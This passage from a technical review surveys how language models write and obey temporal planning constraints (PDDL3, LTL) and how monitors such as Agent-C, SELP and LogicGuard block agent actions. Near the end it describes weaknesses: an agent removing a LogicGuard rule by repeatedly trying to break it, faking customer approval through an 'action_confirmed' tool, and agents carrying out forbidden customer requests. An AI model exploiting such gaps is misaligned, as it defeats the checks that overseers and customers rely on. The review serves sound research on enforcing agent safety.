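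The full results suggest a smaller gap. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues warn that the PDDL3 runs may have used different DeepSeek models from the other runs, because on 1 December 2025 DeepSeek changed which models its general model names referred to. They therefore added DeepSeek-V3.2 in both modes. The table below leaves out DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 and averages the other five models' scores on problems with constraints.

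| Setting | Blocksworld, PDDL | Blocksworld, PDDL3 | CoinCollector, PDDL | CoinCollector, PDDL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | 28.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Generate, then revise | 30.4 | 28.2 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Edit | 31.0 | 25.4 | 28.2 | 19.0 |
| Edit, then revise | 35.2 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |

PDDL3 is 4 to 9 points behind without revision, but the gap almost disappears with it. Since revision responds only to error messages, this suggests that most of the deficit comes from errors that a compiler or planner can report. Even after these repairs, PDDL3's operators brought no overall benefit. The most common remaining mistake in PDDL3 was a missing or incorrect constraints section, while in plain PDDL it was a missing or incorrect predicate.

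It is less certain that rarity causes the errors. The SMT programs did worst on Blocksworld even though they were written in Python, which models have seen vast amounts of. That would be surprising if rarity were the main problem. On CoinCollector tasks with no constraint to write, the same five models averaged 52% with plain PDDL and 39% with PDDL3, and revision again closed the gap. Unfamiliar constraint operators can't explain this difference, because those tasks don't need them.

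The compiler is another possible cause, because TCORE would reject a correct file that used a timed operator such as always-within. Huang and colleagues count compilation and syntax errors together, so we can't tell how many files contained invalid PDDL3 and how many contained valid PDDL3 that TCORE doesn't support.

The PDDL3 prompts also give the model little help. They call it a PDDL3 expert and ask for minimal code, but include no examples or list of the operators. The LTL prompt includes formulas for several common constraints, such as visiting one room before another. If PDDL3's rarity is the problem, adding a few examples might be an easy fix, as it was for the small models in LTLGuard.

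Constraints that need new predicates are difficult in both versions of PDDL. In PDDL3, an action constraint may need a new predicate to record the action. This could explain the poor results on action constraints, but it explains those on state constraints less well, since many state constraints need no new predicate. The "state" category may be harder because it contains whatever didn't fit the other three. State constraints were also harder than action constraints in LTL for the Gemini and DeepSeek models. Huang and colleagues say the evidence on categories is not decisive.

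Many of these problems also occur in plain PDDL. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026) had nine models write roughly 100 domain files. When the models wrote a whole file at once, an average of 32.4% of the files were syntactically valid, rising to 87.0% after up to three corrections. When they wrote one action at a time, 61% to 65% were valid at first and about 93% after corrections.

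Tantakoun and colleagues also found that the models used advanced features such as "forall" and "when" only if the prompt explicitly included them. Both predate PDDL3's constraints. The plain PDDL solution to the corridor-and-pantry task needs "when" for its conditional effect. A model may therefore fail to use a feature that a constraint requires, even if it can write that feature.

*Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2026) addresses the rarity of planning languages differently, using some pipelines in which the model first writes in a more common language, such as a Python wrapper for PDDL. The experiments concern classical planning, so they don't test trajectory constraints.

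Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a PDDL3 benchmark with explicit safety constraints to train models that produce safe plans. Each problem already includes the formal constraints and the model outputs a plan, so success doesn't show that a model can write PDDL3.

### LTL for a whole environment

In most of the translation studies described earlier, a model writes one formula for one requirement. CoPE's LTL experiment asks for much more, because the solver has no PDDL file to tell it how the world works. For the kitchen, pantry and corridor, the formulas have to say all of this:

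| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial state | kitchen ∧ ¬has_coin |
| Location | G(exactly one of kitchen, pantry and corridor is true) |
| Moving | G(kitchen → X(kitchen ∨ pantry ∨ corridor)) ∧ G(pantry → X(pantry ∨ kitchen)) ∧ G(corridor → X(corridor ∨ kitchen)) |
| Taking the coin | G((¬has_coin ∧ ¬pantry) → X ¬has_coin) ∧ G((¬has_coin ∧ X has_coin) → X pantry) ∧ G(has_coin → X has_coin) |
| Goal | F has_coin |
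| Constraint | ¬pantry U corridor |

The formulas for taking the coin mean that the agent can gain it only in the pantry, can't move in the step when it takes the coin, and never loses it afterwards. In a solution, the agent passes through the kitchen, the corridor, the kitchen again and the pantry, takes the coin, and then stays in the pantry forever. To turn this into a plan, a program also needs the direction of each move, which it gets from a separate table that the model writes.

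This approach is practical for CoinCollector because even the largest map needs only 12 propositions, 11 for the rooms and one for the coin. Blocksworld with n blocks has (n + 1)² propositions, or 256 for 15 blocks, and the formulas must specify how each one changes or stays the same. LTL can express this in principle, as De Giacomo and Vardi's proof using classical planning shows for LTLf, but Huang and colleagues limited their test to a domain with simple actions.

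They also left out initial constraints. This may be because the model first describes the environment and then writes an extra formula for the constraint. An initial constraint has to replace part of the description, which this procedure can't do. For example, if the constraint is that the agent starts in the corridor, its formula contradicts the original initial state and no solution exists.

The high LTL scores without constraints, such as 100% for DeepSeek-R1, depend partly on a prompt that explains how to write each part for this domain. The low scores with constraints may also be partly due to the prompt, which instructs the model to translate "only move south" as G(r → X s) for each room r with a room s to its south. This formula requires the agent to move south at every step, although the English only rules out other directions. If the coin's room has a neighbour to the south, the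 agent has to leave before it can take the coin, which makes the task impossible. The formula G(r → X(r ∨ s)) would let the agent stay.

### Writing only the constraint

A model has fewer chances to make a mistake if someone else supplies the domain. Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024) developed *CaStL* for robots that have to choose both their actions and the movements that carry them out. They found that models rarely succeeded in writing PDDL3 constraints directly. CaStL therefore uses several stages to identify the goals, required orders and forbidden actions in an instruction, and translates them into a combination of PDDL and Python. The Python code adds the constraints to an SMT-based planner.

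SMT did badly on Blocksworld in CoPE because the model had to write the entire encoding, including everything that stays the same from one step to the next. In CaStL, the planner produces that encoding, and the model's code only adds conditions. An SMT encoding can also have a variable for each action at each step, which lets one short loop forbid an action. PDDL3 could forbid the action only through a state that reveals it.

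CaStL is weak evidence for using Python over PDDL3 today, because Guo and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Huang and colleagues also say that its constraints were fairly coarse, that it assumed parts of the PDDL were already available, and that its data and code were not public.

Later systems have returned to PDDL3 and temporal logic, but only to express the constraint. Favier, La and colleagues (2025) have a language model refine a user's instruction, split it into more explicit constraints and encode them in PDDL3. The user then watches a simulation of the resulting plan and can correct the constraint. Watching the simulation can expose a reversed `sometime-before`, which produces no error message, if the plan visibly does things in the wrong order.

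In the system from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a language model translates a user's goals and preferences into LTLf. Users can also choose a template, such as ¬in(P2, T) U in(P1, T) for loading package P1 into truck T before package P2. The planning task is already given, so the formula doesn't need to describe how trucks move or what loading does.

In CoPE, Gemini's results on Blocksworld come closest to isolating the effect of adding a constraint. Without constraints, Gemini's descriptions almost always produced a correct plan, so most of its failures with constraints must come from adding them. In the edit setting, it reached 74% with plain PDDL and 61% with PDDL3, and revision raised these scores to 76% and 74%. A more direct comparison would give every model a correct domain file and a short explanation of each language, and ask it to write only the constraint.

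## How often plans written directly by language models break temporal constraints

In direct planning, no solver guarantees that the plan respects a constraint. Huang and colleagues found that adding a one-sentence constraint often halves the success rate, but some of their constraints only change the initial state or the goal. *LexiCon* tests direct planning with up to ten constraints per problem, all of them PDDL3 trajectory constraints.

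### How LexiCon creates problems

A program creates each problem in four steps:

1. It generates an ordinary planning problem and solves it with SymK, a symbolic planner that finds the shortest plan.
2. It looks for constraints that this plan violates, using the five untimed PDDL3 operators. It rejects any constraint that contradicts or duplicates one already chosen.
3. It removes the constraints with LiftedTCORE and runs SymK again. This confirms that a valid plan exists and gives the length of the shortest one.
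4. It translates the problem into English, using a fixed phrase for each proposition and operator.

For an "always" constraint, the program rejects any proposition that is false in the initial state or incompatible with the goal, because no plan could keep it true throughout. It also rejects propositions that are already true throughout the original plan.

The researchers say that the constraints make the shortest plan longer. However, their published algorithm checks each constraint only against the plan that SymK found. If another plan of the same length satisfies the constraint, the shortest plan does not get longer.

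The English descriptions of the constraints stay close to the formal definitions. For example, "always" means that an expression "must hold in every state". The models are therefore unlikely to misread "until" or "before", so the scores mostly reflect planning ability. The prompt asks for an optimal plan, meaning a valid plan of the shortest possible length. A verifier simulates the model's answer and classifies it as invalid, valid but too long, or optimal.

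### From 4 actions to 14

In BabyAI, a simulated environment, an agent moves between rooms, opens doors and carries objects. In one example, the agent starts in room 1 and has to reach a red ball. Without constraints, it can get there through a green door in 4 actions. Adding three constraints raises the minimum to 14 actions.

| Constraint | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| The green door is locked in every state | The agent has to take another route |
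| The agent is in room 1 in at least one state | None, because it starts there |
| If the agent is in room 1 in some state, the purple box is in room 3 then or later | The agent has to take the box to room 3 |

The number of constraints is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty. Most of the extra length comes from moving the box. DeepSeek R1 wrote a plan with 7 actions that avoids the green door and reaches another red ball in room 4, but leaves the box behind. The researchers mention no other fault in this plan. If it has none, avoiding the green door adds at most 3 actions, and moving the box adds at least 7.

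### Results with one to ten constraints

*LexiCon* has 150 problems in each of five environments: BabyAI, Blocksworld, Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and AlfWorld (household tasks). The problems have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 constraints, and each result covers 30 runs. *LexiCon* tested five reasoning models: GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

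The reasoning models often found optimal plans when there were few constraints, but their performance fell sharply as constraints were added. In Blocksworld, o3 produced optimal plans for 76% of the problems with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. Each rate comes from only 30 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88% with one constraint, and as high as about 10% with ten. With ten constraints, most models failed to produce even a valid plan for most problems.

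Models without explicit thinking did much worse. With one constraint, none of them produced a valid plan in Sokoban. In the other environments, they produced these percentages of optimal plans and of all valid plans, including optimal ones:

| Environment | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 17 / 26 | 9 / 17 | 12 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
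| AlfWorld | 0 / 0 | 15 / 21 | 3 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| Blocksworld | 3 / 16 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |
| Logistics | 0 / 3 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |

DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude without thinking found no optimal plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

For safety, the share of valid plans matters more than the share of optimal ones, because a valid plan respects every constraint even if it takes a few unnecessary steps. For example, o3 wrote one of the sample plans included with the benchmark's code, for a Blocksworld problem with five constraints, and that plan is valid but longer than necessary.

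Language models can satisfy a problem's constraints much more often than they find its optimal solution. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tested six models on 200 optimization problems, such as choosing where to build facilities. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of the problems, but no model both satisfied them and found the optimum in more than 30.5%. On facility location, the models satisfied the constraints in 85.0% of problems on average and also found the optimum in 0%. These are not planning problems, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many of o3's plans were valid.

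R1's planning method may partly explain such a gap. The LexiCon researchers read its reasoning and found that it first looks for a plan that satisfies every constraint and then tries to shorten it. R1 sometimes backtracks, for example to carry an object along instead of returning for it later. But it doesn't explore several alternatives in parallel, as a systematic search would, so it can miss the shortest plan.

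Some scores also depend on how the verifier handles badly formatted answers. It replaces any action it can't recognize with the valid action whose spelling is closest, which could repair a plan or change what it does. No more than 3% of the plans by o3 and GPT-5 needed this in any reported test, but 96% of Claude's plans for Sokoban with ten constraints did, as did between 70% and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans for AlfWorld. The Claude and Gemini scores on those tests are therefore less reliable.

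### Why the plans fail

A plan can be invalid in LexiCon without breaking a constraint. LiftedTCORE turns some constraints into preconditions, so the verifier rejects a physically impossible action and a forbidden one in the same way. It also gives the same verdict if the plan misses the goal. To separate these cases, one could run each plan on the original problem and then check the constraints on its state trace.

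The researchers illustrate the causes with three invalid plans for the BabyAI problem:

- **Broken precondition:** o3's plan picks up the purple box without first going to it.
- **Lost track of the state:** Claude's plan drops the box while the agent is facing a door, although dropping requires an empty space in front of the agent. The researchers suggest that Claude may have lost track of the state or imagined a different one.
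- **Ignored constraint:** R1's plan never moves the box to room 3.

A plan can have more than one of these faults. Claude's plan leaves the box in room 2, so it would violate the constraint even if the agent could drop the box there. Adding the missing step to o3's plan would bring it from 12 actions to 13. The shortest valid plan has 14, so o3's plan must have another fault. Counting only the first fault in each plan would therefore underestimate how often models break constraints.

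Models also break preconditions when there are no trajectory constraints. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated four models on problems that required 2 to 30 actions. Most attempts failed to reach the goal, and the most common fault was an action whose precondition was false. Agents that could inspect the current state often acted without checking it. They also rarely recognized impossible tasks, even though they were told that some might be impossible. This matters for constraints because adding a prohibition can make a problem unsolvable. LexiCon doesn't test this, since all of its problems have solutions.

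A model may also give up one requirement to satisfy another. In an example from *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), two trucks have to drive to their targets in parallel. When a control program reported that they would collide, the language models sometimes made one truck wait for the other. The new plan was safe and passed the formal checks, but the trucks no longer drove in parallel. The system gives models several chances to repair a plan, and most plans that still failed after that violated complex temporal constraints.

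### More constraints or longer plans?

In LexiCon, problems with more constraints also tend to need longer plans, so either the number of constraints or the plan length could explain the falling scores. A calculation shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. If o3 had an independent 76% chance of satisfying each constraint, its success rate with k constraints would be 0.76^k.

| Constraints | o3's optimal plans in Blocksworld (%) | 0.76^k (%) |
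|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 |
| 5 | 26 | 25 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |

The differences between the two columns are small enough to be chance. But the same curve would appear if every constraint added a similar number of actions and every action were equally likely to be wrong.

Other experiments suggest that, at least for Gemini-3-Flash, constraints make planning harder even when the plan isn't longer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model solved 97% of the unconstrained problems with 50 blocks, but only 59% of the constrained problems with at most 15 blocks.

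*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) separates the two factors more cleanly, although its models judged traces instead of writing plans. When the researchers increased the number of temporal constraints from 1 to 20 and kept trace length fixed, accuracy fell, especially for smaller models. In a separate test, accuracy also fell as the distance between the relevant events grew. These results suggest that both the number of constraints and the length of a plan could matter.

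Language models also struggle to meet many constraints at once in tasks that involve no planning. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on writing texts with up to 12 simultaneous requirements. With eight requirements, models that met each one about 41% of the time met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.08%, so successes must cluster in certain answers or models. As requirements were added, compliance fell more for those a model had to track throughout the text than for those that needed a single decision. An "always" constraint on a plan also needs continuous tracking, but this experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds for planning.

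A better test for planning would compare problems that have equally long shortest plans but different numbers of constraints. LexiCon could supply the data, since it already computes the length of the shortest plan for every problem.

### Evidence from newer tests

All the models in the LexiCon experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results for 2026 models. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models plan better on tasks without constraints, but those tasks didn't require optimal plans. They describe optimal and temporal planning as open challenges for language models.

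The closest tests from 2026 cover other kinds of constraints. *WorldTravel* (2026) asked ten models to plan trips with an average of more than 15 interdependent time constraints. The best model produced a feasible itinerary for 32.67% of the tasks when it received the information as text. Even with all the relevant values supplied, feasibility reached only 36.67% on tasks with closely linked constraints, so finding the right information was not the main difficulty. Feasibility dropped sharply beyond about ten constraints. These are scheduling problems, so they resemble PDDL3's deadlines more than its rules about the order of states.

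*AdaPlanBench* (2026) tests whether models can adapt their plans to constraints from the environment and the user. GPT-5 scored 67.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.53%, although Gemini had solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' unconstrained tasks. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but this reversal suggests that a model's score on ordinary planning problems may not predict how well it will respect constraints.

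## Checking a generated plan and enforcing a specification during generation

Language models often break constraints that they receive only in English. If a constraint is also written as a formula, a program can check the finished plan against it, check each action while the model is still planning, or check each action just before an agent carries it out. Checking a finished plan can only lead to rejection or repair. Checking each action can steer the model toward a different one, and a check during execution can also use the results of previous actions.

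### Checking a finished plan

In classical planning, a finished plan has exactly one state trace, so evaluating the formula on that trace settles the matter.

If actions can have different outcomes, one plan has several possible traces. Suppose the arm sometimes slips, so that put_down(red) can leave red on top of yellow. A simulation in which the arm doesn't slip satisfies G ¬on(red, yellow), even though the plan can break the rule. Model checking covers such cases by searching for a path on which the formula is false. The model checker takes as input a transition system, which specifies the possible initial states and every possible change from one state to the next. In bounded model checking, a solver searches only for paths up to a fixed length.

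Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models write the transition system. They used plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks, and simplified the task to deciding whether each plan was valid. The language model turned an English description into an LTL formula for the goal and a program for the model checker NuSMV. The program had a true-or-false variable for each fact, an update rule for each action and a counter that stepped through the plan. For comparison, they also asked the models directly whether each plan was valid.

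The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that are accepted. Accuracy and F1 leave out plans that received no verdict because NuSMV couldn't process the program. The last column, calculated from the others, counts those plans as failures.

| Model | Method | No verdict (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Correct verdicts, all plans (%) |
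|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.87 | 95.89 | 96.30 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | unaided judgement | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.61 | 52.06 | 51.48 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | unaided judgement | 0 | 80.37 | 79.95 | 80.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both did better when they judged plans directly than when they used the model checker NuSMV. With GPT-4o, about 41% of the plans that NuSMV accepted were invalid. GPT-5 did far better, but it took about three times as long with NuSMV as without it.

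NuSMV proves that a formula is true only of the transition system it receives, and here the language model wrote both the formula and the system. If the language model omits the condition that a block must be clear before the arm can pick it up, NuSMV will accept a plan that pulls the blue block out from under the red one. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's programs passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

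Their encoding also seems to allow two kinds of error. They write the goal as F goal, which is true even if the plan reaches the goal and then undoes it. They use preconditions as guards on the updates, so an impossible action may have no effect instead of invalidating the plan. A human-written domain file, such as the ones VAL used to check plans in CoPE, removes the language model from this step. The study tested only goals, so it doesn't show how well models would formalize trajectory constraints for a model checker.

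*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a formula only to guide a language model's review of a plan. The model translates a household task into LTL, and Spot checks the syntax. The model then reviews the plan one action at a time, using the neighbouring actions and the formula's atomic propositions. It can keep, move or remove an action, or insert a missing one. No program evaluates the formula on the plan, so the method gives no formal guarantee. The formula in the tea-making example is F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve, which a plan can satisfy even if it serves the tea first.

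The LTL formula also made little difference to the results. With Claude as the reviewer, the plans had an average of 9.47 order errors, compared with 9.80 without the LTL step and 16.48 without the review. An order error is a position where the plan's action differs from the one in a reference plan, not a violation of a temporal rule, so a single extra action near the start can cause errors at many later positions.

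### Which rules can be enforced step by step

A plan violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. "Never put red on yellow" is a safety property, and so is "do not delete the data until a backup exists" if "until" is weak. A property such as "red is on the table at some point" is a liveness property, because however a plan begins, some continuation could still satisfy it.

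A program can enforce a safety property by checking each action and blocking any that would break it. If every available action would break the rule, the agent can stop, because what it has done so far still satisfies the rule. (This assumes that the agent can stop, which may not be true of a car in the middle of overtaking.)

Stopping the agent doesn't enforce an "eventually" property, because an agent that stops too soon violates it. A single action violates the property only if it makes the property impossible to satisfy. The program therefore has to look ahead to check that the agent can still satisfy the property, and it must not let the agent finish until it has done so.

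The automaton for a formula provides part of this lookahead. In an example from *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, a drone has to visit seven rooms, including a green, a purple and a blue one. One rule allows it to visit purple or blue after green, but not both. GPT-4's plan visits green third, before purple and blue. That visit doesn't break the rule, but the drone can no longer complete the task without breaking it, so the automaton for the task and rules combined has already reached a dead end. A monitor that checked only the rule about the green room would not detect the problem until the drone had entered both purple and blue.

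Because the automaton encodes only the formula, it would still miss a dead end caused by a locked room.

### Blocking actions while the model plans

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier system of this kind for robots. A language model translates English rules into LTL, an expert checks the formulas, and a program combines them into one automaton. Before each action, a monitor works out how the action would change the atomic propositions and blocks it if the automaton would reach a dead end. A language model then explains the violation in English, and the planning model uses the explanation to choose again.

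In one example, a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. Once the book is on the shelf, the robot must visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The robot tries to finish without doing either, and the monitor stops it. It then does both but passes through a hallway on the way, which means it must also visit a statue. It tries to finish before visiting the statue, and the monitor stops it again. The monitor thus enforces "eventually" rules mainly by controlling when the robot may stop.

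Yang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with one to five constraints. One set of tests used only constraints on the order of rooms, and the other also included constraints on objects. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that completed the task, followed by the percentage that violated no constraints.

| Agent | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
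|---|---|---|
| No access to the rules | 90 / 38 | 94 / 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 / 56 | 100 / 56 |
| Safety chip, formulas not reviewed | 76 / 84 | 88 / 94 |
| Safety chip, formulas reviewed by experts | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |

The monitor enforced the formulas reliably, so most of the gap between the last two rows comes from translation errors. Fewer tasks succeeded without expert review because a wrong formula can also block actions that the task requires.

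SELP blocks actions inside the language model's own text generation. It has three parts:

1. **Voting on the formula.** A language model explains and paraphrases the user's command 20 times, and a fine-tuned translator writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. Spot groups the logically equivalent formulas, and SELP uses one from the largest group.
2. **Ruling out actions.** A program converts the formula into an automaton. If an action would lead to a dead end, SELP sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. In one example, the planning model gives landmarks A, B and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04. After the automaton rules out A, B has a probability of 0.76 and D has 0.16.
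3. **Fine-tuning the planner.** The automaton can tell whether a plan is allowed, but not whether it is fast. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the planning model on the fastest allowed plans they found by search and simulation.

Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone tasks and from 87.4% to 95.2% on tasks where a robot arm sorts blocks. Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote is reliable if the translator is right more than half the time, but this also requires its errors to be sufficiently independent, since voting can't correct a misreading that most of the 200 formulas share.

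The next table compares whole systems. A plan counts as safe only if it satisfies the entire specification, including the task itself, and running out of time counts as a failure.

| Method | Safe drone plans (%) | Safe robot-arm plans (%) | Planning time, drone (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| Safety chip with GPT-4 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 28.1 |
| Exhaustive search using the automaton | 84.6 | 74.0 | 140.7 |
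| SELP without blocking | 80.8 | 69.6 | 2.9 |
| SELP without planner fine-tuning | 77.8 | 81.4 | 10.1 |
| SELP, planner fine-tuned on the other domain | 86.6 | 87.2 | 4.8 |
| SELP | 95.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 |

Much of SELP's advantage over the safety chip comes from training its planner on similar tasks. When the planner had been trained only on robot-arm tasks, the advantage on drone tasks shrank from about 11 percentage points to two. Fine-tuning also reduced the average execution time of safe drone plans from 968 to 582 time steps.

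All of SELP's drone plans completed the required visits, so the 4.8% that failed must have broken a constraint. Wrong formulas are probably the main cause, because an automaton built from a correct formula should have ruled those plans out.

The type of automaton could be another cause. SELP uses Büchi automata, which are designed for infinite sequences. Wu and colleagues say they consider only co-safe formulas, meaning those that a finite trace can satisfy no matter how it continues. But their drone example includes "always" rules, which are not co-safe. One requires the drone to go to the cyan or white room immediately after the black room. The program might accept a plan that ends in the black room, depending on how it checks whether a plan is complete.

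### Checking tool calls before they run

Software agents act by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call before it runs. Its specification language has five main predicates and lets users combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

| Predicate | Meaning |
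|---|---|
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ comes after a call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ comes before a call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | a call to P that satisfies φ occurs, followed at some point by a call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| Forall(P, φ) | every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | at least one call to P satisfies φ |

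Before resembles the sometime-before operator for actions and takes its arguments in the same order. But its conditions can also refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and stored data. For example, an online shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. One Before rule covers every order and customer, including those added later.

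When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of previous calls and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to propose something else. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text of the call. With commercial models that don't reveal all their token probabilities, it has to prompt the model again.

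If a rule requires an agent to close any file it opens, this check still lets the agent open one, because the agent can close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Z3 finds that the completed record would break the rule, and the session ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules. They can't guarantee that an agent will fulfil an After rule, since the agent may never make the required call.

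The evaluation of Agent-C used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Conformance is the percentage of runs that obeyed the policy, and utility is the percentage that obeyed it and completed the task.

| Model | Domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
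| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every case. This is expected if the enforced rules match the policy used for scoring, so utility is the more informative result. Utility rose most for the weakest model. Part of the gain may come from how utility is defined, because a task completed by breaking the policy earns no credit.

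For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 scenarios in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail scenarios and GPT-5 in 3.9%. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any of them. Seventeen scenarios provide only limited evidence about attacks that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

Writing the rules may not always require an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, adding some unnecessary checks, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the hand-written ones. Kamath and colleagues report this comparison only for ordinary customers, so it doesn't show whether the generated rules would stop an attacker.

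### Learning efficiency rules from past runs

The rules in Agent-C come from a policy. In Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, a second language model, the critic, writes rules after studying what the acting model did in earlier runs. Most of these rules prevent wasted effort. They have the form

G(condition → X(action allowed or forbidden)).

For example, G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe) prevents an agent in the game Minecraft from making a second wooden pickaxe while it has one. The formula needs the X because it pairs each action with the state that follows it. Rules that forbid an action are safety properties, so a verifier can enforce them one action at a time. If the acting model, GPT-4.1, outputs a forbidden action, the verifier sends it the violated rule and prompts it for another action.

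Without LogicGuard, the agent mined a diamond in four of five attempts, averaging 45.5 actions in the successful runs. With LogicGuard, it succeeded in all five, averaging 35.8 actions. The share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%.

On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. For up to two rounds, its critic analyzed the failed tasks and wrote new rules, so the agent had more chances to complete those tasks. Gokhale and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent would have completed with the same number of attempts but no new rules.

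The critic can also write bad rules. If the same rule blocks the agent too often, LogicGuard removes it, and if the rules leave no possible action, LogicGuard falls back on a minimal hand-written set. Removing rules this way is sensible for efficiency rules but would be dangerous for safety rules, because an agent could get rid of a rule by repeatedly trying to break it. LogicGuard can also enforce fixed rules written by experts, although the experiments used only the critic's rules, apart from a hand-written filter in one baseline.

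### When the trigger never occurs

The four-action Blocksworld plan satisfies this formula:

G(holding(yellow) → F on-table(yellow)).

The trace satisfies the formula only because the arm never picks up yellow, which is called vacuous satisfaction. One can test for this by replacing the part after the arrow with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬holding(yellow). If the trace satisfies this version too, the condition before the arrow was never true.

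Vacuous satisfaction is often harmless, since an agent that never opens a file doesn't have to close one. But it can hide a mistake in the specification, such as a trigger that uses an invented proposition and so never becomes true. If the trigger is supposed to occur, the specification should require it with F trigger or, in Agent-C, with Exists.

An agent can also satisfy rules vacuously by doing nothing. Before, After and Forall are all true if the agent calls no tools, so an agent that refused every request would score 100% for conformance under such rules and cause no harm, but its utility would be low. In the book delivery example, the robot can't avoid its errands by doing nothing, because the task requires it to put the book on the shelf.

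### What each guarantee depends on

All of these methods guarantee only that a plan or agent satisfies the formal specification, and only under certain conditions.

| Method | Guarantee | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a trace | this plan satisfies the formula | the formula, the initial state and the domain description |
| Model checking | every possible path satisfies the formula, up to any length limit | the formula and the transition system |
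| Safety chip | no action breaks a rule, and the agent doesn't finish with an obligation unmet | the formula, the truth values of its propositions and the predicted effects of actions |
| SELP | the finished plan satisfies the formula | the formula chosen by vote, the link between actions and propositions, and the finite reading of the automaton |
| Agent-C | a session that ends normally satisfies the rules | the rules, the recorded calls and the functions that read stored data |
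| LogicGuard | no action breaks a rule while the rule is in force | the propositions and the critic's rules |

VerifyLLM isn't in the table because it offers no such guarantee.

Even expert review can't ensure that a formula is correct, since people who know LTL sometimes misread it too. A formula can also easily omit a condition, as one does in Agent-C's retail example. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The rule Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", so another part of the system has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

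Checking a correct formula can still give the wrong result if its propositions have the wrong truth values. The τ-bench policies require the customer's confirmation before some actions. To represent this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed, which records the customer's approval. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the record satisfies the rule without the customer's approval. A more reliable version would take the confirmation directly from the customer's interface.

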